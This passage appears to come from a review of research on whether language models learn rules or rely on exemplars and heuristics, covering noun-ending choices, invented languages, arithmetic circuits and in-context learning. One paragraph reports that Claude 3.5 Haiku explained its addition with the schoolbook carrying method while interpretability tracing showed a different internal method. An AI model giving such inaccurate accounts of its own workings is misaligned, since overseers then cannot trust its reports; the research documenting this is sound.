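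The models predict different nouns for "pepulative". Both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity", because the most reliable matching rule adds *-ity* after *-tive*. The Pile also has more *-ity* nouns than *-ness* nouns from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 against 27, and the exemplar model based on types predicts *-ity* as well. But the adjectives most like "pepulative" include "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile against 26 for "manipulativity". "Manipulative" therefore adds about 59 times as much to the sum for *-ness* as to the sum for *-ity* when the exemplar model counts tokens, but the same amount to both when it counts types. The exemplar model based on tokens predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

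The table gives the number of different nouns in the Pile, followed by the share of GPT-J's choices that each model predicted.

| Ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
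| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The four models perform equally well on the regular endings, as expected. The token-based exemplar model performs best on the variable ones, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy best explains how GPT-J extends the pattern.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. For *-ous*, the exemplar model based on token counts beats the best rule learner by .703 to .657, which is statistically significant but amounts to about two words in 50. For *-ive*, the margin is .688 to .662, little more than one word, and not significant. The model still misses about three in ten of GPT-J's choices on these endings, where guessing would get half right. The exemplar model based on types does worse than the rule learner on both endings, so storing exemplars improved the match to GPT-J only when combined with token counts.

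GPT-J is also an old and small model. In the study's preprint, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The token-based exemplar model again did best, with .800 for *-ous*, but for *-ive* it scored .500, the level expected from guessing. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so the researchers had to use the models they had fitted to the Pile. A poor match may therefore mean only that GPT-4 learned from different text.

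### Do frequent regular words matter?

Some theories combine the two accounts, with rules for regular forms and analogy for irregular ones. Pinker and Prince, who criticised the past-tense network, later defended such a view. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on real words. For 89.5% of 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings, GPT-J gave the higher probability to the noun that was more frequent in the Pile. Much of this agreement must come from memory of particular words, since an ending like *-ive* gives little indication of which noun is more common.

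They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns, the *-ity* form or the *-ness* form, appears in the Pile, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. They reasoned that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, this preference should be equally strong for a noun that appeared five times and one that appeared five hundred times. Instead, the preference was stronger for frequent nouns with all ten adjective endings and all 12 prompts, even for endings like *-less* that almost always take *-ness*. Frequency had the least effect where the adjective's ending already settled the choice and the most where both *-ity* and *-ness* were plausible, as an exemplar model predicts.

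This result refutes the version of the rule account in which a learner discards regular words once it can regenerate them. But a learner could have the rule and also remember common words, which would still give frequent words a larger margin. People seem to do this to some extent. Houghton and Kapatsinski point to a 1986 study in which people appeared to retrieve frequent regular forms whole instead of assembling them. The invented words are better evidence of how GPT-J treats words it has never seen, and its margins on them were small.

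### Counting words or counting occurrences

According to linguists who study usage, people become willing to extend a pattern to new words when many different words follow it (a high type count). Hearing a particular form often (a high token count) strengthens that form but does not seem to make people extend its pattern. "Went" is one of the most common past tenses in English, which helps it resist becoming "goed", but nobody forms a new past tense by copying it.

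To compare GPT-J with people, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives, with 11 people judging each word. The exemplar model based on types matched the majority choice best, scoring .760 for *-ive* and .640 for *-ous*. GPT-J scored .632 and .503, and GPT-4 scored .440 and .400. The researchers attribute the lower scores to both models' reliance on token counts, and suggest that larger models may rely on them even more.

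But the people hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached .096 for *-ive* and .054 for *-ous*. Thirteen of them generally used *-ity* after *-ous* and nine generally used *-ness*. When 11 people disagree this much, a different 11 could easily produce a different majority, so GPT-4's low scores are weak evidence about whether it handles these words as a person would.

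People rate a rare word like "precancellation" as familiar because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, those made of recognisable parts had higher familiarity ratings than the rest, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities than the rest. Its probabilities closely followed the words' frequencies. This fits the idea that GPT-J does not generalise over types, although probability measures how likely a word is to occur, not how familiar it seems.

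Counting types would not explain every model's behaviour either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports on five kinds of small model trained to inflect verbs, including some with irregular stem changes. Accuracy on 15 invented verbs fell for all five, from 43–49% to 32–42%, when the share of irregular verbs in the training data rose from 10% to 90%. A learner that generalised over types should have extended the irregular pattern more readily as that share rose.

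### Following rules in invented languages

GPT-J had to learn the choice between *-ity* and *-ness* from text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a new rule stated in the prompt. The title refers to a 2021 phrase for the view that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without access to meaning. If that were all they did, they should fail to follow a rule that demands very unlikely text.

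The researchers described invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without instruction training, and Qwen with and without a written chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. The rules fell into three families.

In the story family, one prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another also asked for an ordinary story but listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models merely echoed the prompt, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. Rare pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story after the second prompt and 57% after the third. OLMo and Qwen showed a similar jump. Llama used hardly any rare pairs in either case, and the difference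 was not significant.

In the verb family, models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each verb and mark it with *-qw*. A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to be related, so this instruction works against what the models learned in pretraining. All the models still chose less closely related verbs under this version, but they also marked fewer verbs correctly.

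The translation family was the hardest. One task combined about 15 constraints on words, endings and word order. For instance, *-qw* marked the past in one part of the system and the future in another, so copying the endings would give the wrong tense. On this task, all the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. The other task had about 17 constraints and an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with a chain of thought had a median score of .65 and occasionally matched the key exactly. GPT-4o scored .06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

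To check that models were not recalling these languages from training, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also tried to predict how the correct translations would begin from the word statistics of the same corpora, which almost always failed. The search could not cover the private training data of GPT-4o and Qwen, the models that did best, but it is very unlikely that anyone had already published these particular combinations of rules.

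Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions that depend on meaning. The results rule out an explanation based only on which symbols tend to occur together. They are not evidence that a model applies a rule to every case alike, and the researchers do not claim this. Performance dropped sharply when the rules removed familiar letters and spacing, though a program that applied the same rules would perform equally well whichever symbols it had to write.

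### Working out logical rules from examples

Finding a rule from labelled examples falls between learning from text and following a stated rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people learn what a made-up word like "wudsy" means. They see small sets of shapes that vary in colour, size and form, say which ones are wudsy, and then learn the right answers. The study tests language models on the same 112 rules, with the shapes described in words and all earlier answers included in the prompt.

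Thirty-four of the rules needed only "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small, but not both". On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 scored 98.7% on these rules and people scored 93.2%. The other 78 rules compared an object with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object". GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these, a smaller model called Gemma scored 78.4%, and people scored 79.2%.

Different rules can produce the same accuracy, so the researchers also had GPT-4 write down its rule before labelling each new set. Its labels followed the written rule about 96% of the time. By the end, it had found a rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the others. Where the true rule was "one of the smallest", it wrote roughly that an object had to be large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle. Rules like this combine the features of earlier positive examples,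 so they work more like a list of exemplars even though they have the form of a logical rule.

Loo and colleagues take the 96% as evidence that GPT-4 used the rules it wrote. That may be true for this set-up, but GPT-4 wrote each rule first, so the rule was already in its context when it chose the labels. It was also less accurate when it had to write rules, with 93.4% right on the simpler ones, which suggests that writing them changed how it solved the task.

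They then fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers. The tuned model accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the best earlier theory, a program with logical operators built in. The fit held for 20 rules left out of the tuning, so Gemma had learned something more general than the individual rules. It did not hold for rules about majorities and minorities, which used concepts absent from the tuning data.

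### Which findings are compatible

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different tasks. GPT-J relies on similar words when no rule is stated, and GPT-4o can follow a rule given in the prompt. Similarly, a person who says "pepulativeness" because it sounds right can still follow a written instruction to end every noun in *-qw*.

A model that learns abstractions can still use exemplars. The exemplar model compared words only by sound, but a learner could also compare them by meaning or grammatical role, which would extend analogy well beyond surface patterns. Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that abstractions and exemplars can be separated in a neural network, since the same weights hold what the model knows about a word and about its class. If they are right, the question of whether a network stores rules or exemplars may have no clear answer, but we can still ask whether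 frequency and resemblance change its output. The studies agree that they do, and none of the models treated all the cases under a rule alike. Frequency affected GPT-J even on regular words, every model did worse with unfamiliar symbols in the invented languages, and Gemma failed on unfamiliar concepts.

Hofmann and colleagues' suggestion that language models cannot abstract away from frequency fits the evidence least well. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, studied a distinction that some psychologists thought nobody could learn from associations. People agree that aeroplanes have both wings and passengers. They also agree that aeroplanes have wings because they are aeroplanes, but are much less willing to say the same of passengers. The researchers collected people's ratings of 208 such statements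 and compared them with ratings from eight language models.

In six small models, the apparent grasp of the distinction largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property is. After the same correction, GPT-3.5 showed only a weak effect, while GPT-4's ratings still clearly separated the two kinds of property. The researchers measured the similarity of internal representations in the small models but asked the GPT models for ratings, so some of the difference may come from the method. But GPT-4 is also the model whose choice of noun endings seemed to depend most on token counts. If both results hold, GPT-4 relies on frequency when it forms new words, but not in everything it has learned.

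## What models compute inside: the case of arithmetic

The studies of noun endings and invented languages inferred a model's method from its output. Researchers can also look inside the network, and arithmetic is a good place to do so because addition has an undisputed rule. The column method taught in school finds the one correct sum of any two numbers, however long they are.

### How researchers find a circuit

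A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that together do a particular job. To find one, researchers change an internal value and see whether the answer changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They also ran an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and saved the activity of every part of the network. Then they ran the subtraction again, but replaced the activity of one part with the saved activity from the other prompt. If that part has nothing to do with arithmetic, the model still answers 158. If it matters, 158 becomes less likely or 38 becomes more likely. The researchers measured the effect as

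effect = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. They averaged this over many prompts, and the parts with large effects made up the circuit.

The researchers tested a circuit by replacing the activity of each part of the model outside it with that part's average activity over many arithmetic prompts, then measuring how high the right answer still scored. The result, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every part averaged out.

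### Networks that learn only addition

The clearest results come from tiny networks that learn only modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock the fixed number is 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Similarly, 100 + 50 gives 37 when the fixed number is the prime 113.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), someone discovered it after forgetting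 to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the trained network used. It places each number on a circle, at an angle *wa* for the number *a*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the identities

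cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, which is exactly when *c* is the right answer. For example, the right answer for 100 + 50 is 37, and 100 + 50 − 37 = 113.

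With a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores nearly as high as the right one. The network used five frequencies and added up their scores. The table compares the right answer with one that is eight too high, weighting all five frequencies equally.

| Frequency *k* | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Eight too high | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

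To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

They also followed the five frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised sums and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed gradually, while the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. The memorised answers faded only in the next few thousand passes, when the network began to get unseen sums right. The training procedure included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, and the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a store of separate answers. Without weight decay or something like it, the networks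 never learned to get unseen sums right.

Beckmann and Queloz call the end state "principled understanding", meaning that a compact circuit has replaced many memorised facts. The circuit may differ from one a person would design, and it can vary between training runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned a different method, called "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock", and in which one network could run several methods in parallel. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer Transformer learned to multiply modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition. This is possible because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113.

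### A bag of heuristics in language models

Nikankin and colleagues searched for arithmetic circuits in four language models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J from 2021, Pythia-6.9B from 2023, and two sizes of Llama 3 from 2024. Their detailed results are for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

In this model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. A neuron here is a unit that becomes active for certain inputs and then raises the scores of certain tokens. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

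One of these neurons becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder on division by a given number. Each neuron applies a heuristic, a partial shortcut that can find the answer only in combination with others. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of 155 to 165. Only 158 gets all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it both from an algorithm and from memorised sums.

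An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most influential neurons to at least one heuristic. The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial because the model also uses other heuristics on each problem. When the researchers switched off neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

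Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, though the researchers had expected wrong answers to come from having too few. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons added a little less on average to the score of the correct answer. For example, a neuron that responds to an even first number may fail to respond to 226, a kind of failure that cannot occur in a rule-based program.

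Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could look for a switch like the one in the small networks. They found none. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and the final set of heuristics developed gradually until step 143,000.

These labels depend on the researchers' own list of heuristics, and they counted a neuron as matching a heuristic if 60% of its strongest inputs fitted it. Neurons that look like a loose collection under these labels could still be part of a more orderly structure.

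### Separate circuits for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, such as the 7 and 1 in 347 + 231. They found one group of neurons for units, one for tens and one for hundreds, with little overlap. ("Modular" in the title refers to separate modules, not to remainders.)

The researchers then copied activity from one problem into another, much as in the search for circuits. While the model was working on 347 + 231, which is 578, they gave its units group the activity that group has during 261 + 512, which is 773. The model's answer became 573, so only the last digit came from the other problem. The table shows how often copying activity this way in addition problems produced exactly the predicted answer.

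| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the exchange worked, it mostly left the other digits alone, which is good evidence that the columns are separate. But it often failed, especially in the largest model, so these groups cannot be the whole mechanism. The groups are also large. Together they included about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

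The main tests avoided carrying, without which column addition is just three separate sums. In a further test, the researchers gave the units group its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a one to the tens. If the group also handled the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. Instead, the answer that gained most was 572, so something else in the network must handle carries. The researchers did not find out what.

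Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics are often fragments of the digit circuits. As this would predict, the hundreds group included a neuron for results between 900 and 999, and the units group included one for even results. They examined only the highest-scoring neurons, and did so by eye, so the suggestion is plausible but not well tested.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024, computes a single sum. Most neurons in such a model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features, units that more often respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which, and tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the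 original model.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The candidates ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. Neither path carries a one, because the rough sum includes both numbers in full. But the rough sum must be within about 5 of the true sum, or the nearest candidate will be wrong by ten.

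When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This accurately described the method people learn in school, but the researchers had traced a different one inside the model. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found that the model was still using the same features. In their explanation, a model learns to add as training adjusts its weights, but learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write.

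The step that combines 6 and 9 is more general than a memorised sum. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

This account is detailed but covers very few cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The substitute network also reproduces the original imperfectly.

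### The same sum as symbols, words or code

Models often solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. The smaller Llama 3 model correctly answered 75% of a set of multiplications written in symbols, 97% of the same set written in Python code and 65% written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) investigated whether different neurons handle the three forms.

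They ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, separately for each form, and the most important ones were largely the same across forms. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, and switching them off destroyed it. They then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

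Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied neurons are close to the output, and in the successful run they were already producing the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that all three forms share the last stage of the calculation, but it can't show what went wrong earlier in the failed runs.

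### Comparing quantities with units

Asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a person would probably convert one to the other's unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 on such questions. For quantities with numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

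(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the gap between the numbers is 1.96 on a base-10 log scale, and the gap between the units is −2. The total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers used different pieces of information to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in this preference that each prediction explained for the smallest Qwen3 model on metric lengths. In close comparisons, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

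| Information used in the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The correct total | .690 | .022 |
| Both lengths converted to one scale | .692 | .035 |
| The exact gaps between numbers and between units | .712 | .063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | .817 | .763 |

A model that exactly added the gap between the numbers and the gap between the units on a logarithmic scale would never be wrong, because this is equivalent to converting the units. Qwen3 seems to use both gaps, but too coarsely. Coarse estimates cannot determine which quantity is larger when the two gaps favor opposite answers by nearly the same amount, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m.

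Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the model's internal representations of the number gap and the unit gap with those from other comparisons. The answers moved in the predicted direction more often than when they altered representations of the converted lengths, which supports the idea that the model treats numbers and units separately. The test is not evidence of coarseness, because its predictions used the exact gaps. The researchers also say that their results do not rule out other mechanisms.

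### What would count as having learned the rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers therefore can't show which of the two they were following. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They argue that a good test score does not establish that a model has learned a rule, even if the test contains unfamiliar cases.

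The argument applies to people as well, so on its own it can't show that models are worse off than people. Kripke's answer for people was that a community keeps correcting its members, and Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of past judgements. Their practical criterion, which seems more useful, is that a learner that has the addition rule should still add longer numbers correctly, or get worse only gradually as memory and precision run out. The models they tested were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but their accuracy collapsed beyond that length. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed suddenly beyond it.

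Heuristics like those found in Llama 3 could in principle match the rule over a limited range. If every neuron responded exactly when it should, and the neurons together always favoured the right answer, the model would get every sum up to 1,000 right. The schoolbook method also relies on memorised sums such as 6 + 9, but it repeats the same step for each column, including any carry, so it works for numbers of any length. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a sum in the millions. Nanda and colleagues' network has a similar limit, because its method is exact for the numbers 0 to 112 but it cannot take any other number as input.

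In all of these language-model experiments, the model had to produce its answer directly. A model that writes out its working could use its small sums on one column at a time and record the carries in the text. This might supply the repetition that the heuristics lack. Sasaki and colleagues point out that this process will be harder to trace, because the relevant information may be spread over many of the tokens the model has written.

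## Learning from the prompt compared with learning in the weights

Llama 3's heuristics for arithmetic came from a great many small changes to its weights. A model can also pick up a pattern within a single prompt. After "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", it will usually continue with "purple", although no instruction mentions colours. The examples change only the model's activations, the temporary values its units compute while it reads.

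Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, compared in-context and in-weight learning on the same tasks. The two did best with examples in different orders, and only in-context learning recombined known parts.

### Grouped and shuffled examples

Russin and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network could produce two effects seen in people, using tasks from experiments on human learning. People learn better from blocked examples (all of one category, then all of the other) when a simple rule separates the categories, and from interleaved examples (the two categories shuffled together) when no simple rule does. Psychologists often explain this with two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that slowly absorbs associations.

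In the first task, the items represent lines that vary in length and orientation. Each feature has eight possible values, giving 64 items, each of which belongs to category A or B. In the rule-like version, length alone determines the category, so short lines are A and long lines are B. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories is rotated by 45 degrees, so the category depends on both features and the rule is hard to put into words. The network sees 32 labelled items, 16 from each category, and is tested on the other 32.

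The researchers began with small Transformers whose weights were random. These networks could not use examples in their input, so they could learn only through weight updates. With interleaved examples, they learned nearly all the studied items. With blocked examples, they ended at 50%, because training on the second category erased what they had learned about the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both categories depend on the same weights, and training on the second includes no examples of the first to correct changes that damage what was learned earlier.

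To produce in-context learning, they trained other networks on 12,000 tasks of the same form, each with its own pair of features and assignment of labels. Memorizing answers doesn't help because the right label changes from task to task, so the network has to work out the categories from the examples in its input. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on new tasks.

The second task tests whether a learner can recombine what it knows. Five colours and five animals make 25 coloured animals, each with a place on a grid, and networks saw nine of them. In the rule-like version, the colour might fix the horizontal position and the animal the vertical one, so a learner that has seen where the blue elephant and the red alligator belong can work out where the blue alligator belongs. In the rotated version, changing either the colour or the animal changes both coordinates.

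| Task and route | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, weight updates only (studied items) | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| Lines, examples in context only (new items) | 99.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Animals, weight updates only (studied items) | 44.6% | 100% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Animals, examples in context only (new items) | 100% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

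The networks that learned only through weight updates memorised the nine animals when the examples were interleaved, but they failed on the 16 new combinations in every condition. The networks that had examples in context placed all 16 correctly, provided the task was rule-like and the examples were blocked.

Russin and colleagues then continued to train the pretrained networks on each new task, so that they could learn both in context and through weight updates. On rule-like, blocked tasks, the networks were right almost from the start, and their weights hardly changed. On rotated tasks, in-context learning failed and the networks learned through weight updates instead. Their accuracy on the studied lines reached 100% when the examples were interleaved and 61.8% when they were blocked.

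Success in context reduces learning in the weights because the error signal is smaller when the model already expects the answer, as with the keys and the cabinet. If the examples in the prompt let the model give the right label a probability of 0.99, the error signal is a fiftieth of what it would be if the model could only guess between two labels. People who hold a rule in working memory similarly learn faster, but they make fewer errors to learn from and retain less afterwards. A model trained on prompts that contain enough examples to solve the task may therefore do badly without those examples.

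The networks' in-context learning favoured simple rules and grouped examples because all 12,000 practice tasks were rule-like and blocked. When the researchers used rotated practice tasks for the animal grid, the pattern reversed. In-context learning then did well on rotated tasks and badly on rule-like ones, and weight updates caused forgetting on the rule-like ones, though less severely. In this study, "rule-like" therefore means something close to "built from features the network already knows".

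Language models are better evidence, since nobody trained them on these tasks. Russin and colleagues tested the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, using nine coloured animals. On the rule-like grid, Llama 2 placed 93.9% of new animals correctly after blocked examples and 83.0% after interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, but that difference was not statistically significant with only 80 answers per condition. On the rotated grid, Llama 2 scored about 24% and GPT-3.5 about 1%. The researchers suspect that the blocking advantage comes from ordinary writing, which tends to put related examples next to each other.

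The researchers separately varied the order of examples within a prompt and the order of training steps. Blocked examples in the prompt combined with shuffled training steps gave good generalisation without forgetting.

### When reasoning in words helps to find a pattern

Language models have a third resource that the small networks lacked, a written chain of thought. They can use it to look for a rule in words and then apply the rule, which resembles explicit learning in people. Looking for rules does not always help people. In Reber's 1976 study, the group advised to look for the rules of his grammar did worse than the group without that advice, and some later studies, though not all, found the same result.

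Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave language models the same kind of task. They generated 100 artificial grammars and 4,400 problems. In each problem, the model saw 15 strings from one grammar and judged whether a new string belonged with them. Half of the new strings belonged, and the other half were made by changing one letter in a legal string, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

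| Model | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Of the eight models compared, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse. The researchers also ran o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that always reasons before it answers, on 440 of the problems. It scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o without chain of thought. These scores come from two different models, and the 440 problems were evidently easier for GPT-4o than the full set.

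Liu and colleagues argue that language expresses broad, simple patterns well but complicated grammars poorly, so putting the pattern into words loses information. The design of the test suggests, more specifically, that a written search for the grammar may lead a model away from a cue that works. Changing one letter will often create a letter pair that occurs in none of the 15 examples, so a model could score well by noticing unfamiliar pairs, as Perruchet and Pacteau's students did.

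In another of their tasks, models had to learn labels that followed a general pattern with exceptions. With chain of thought, models needed up to 331% more passes through the examples. Here too, the reasoning tends towards a broad rule when the task requires remembering individual cases. But chain of thought improved scores on a logic task where models otherwise did no better than chance.

These models date from 2024, and later tests give a more mixed picture. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason. In one experiment, the models read paragraphs containing invented nouns, five with the regular plural ending *-ka* and four with endings of their own. Asked for the plural of new nouns, o3-mini used *-ka* 75.6% of the time and GPT-4o 41.7%, compared with 65% for adults in the original study. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in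 a second experiment, where each sentence paired certain small marker words with certain content words. It rejected nearly all the test sentences, including the grammatical ones, because it compared each with the sentences it had read and accepted only exact matches. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences, and neither model accepted an ungrammatical one.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out the rules of a game from a short record of play in chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game or blackjack. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as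 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, and reasoning models less than 25% of the time.

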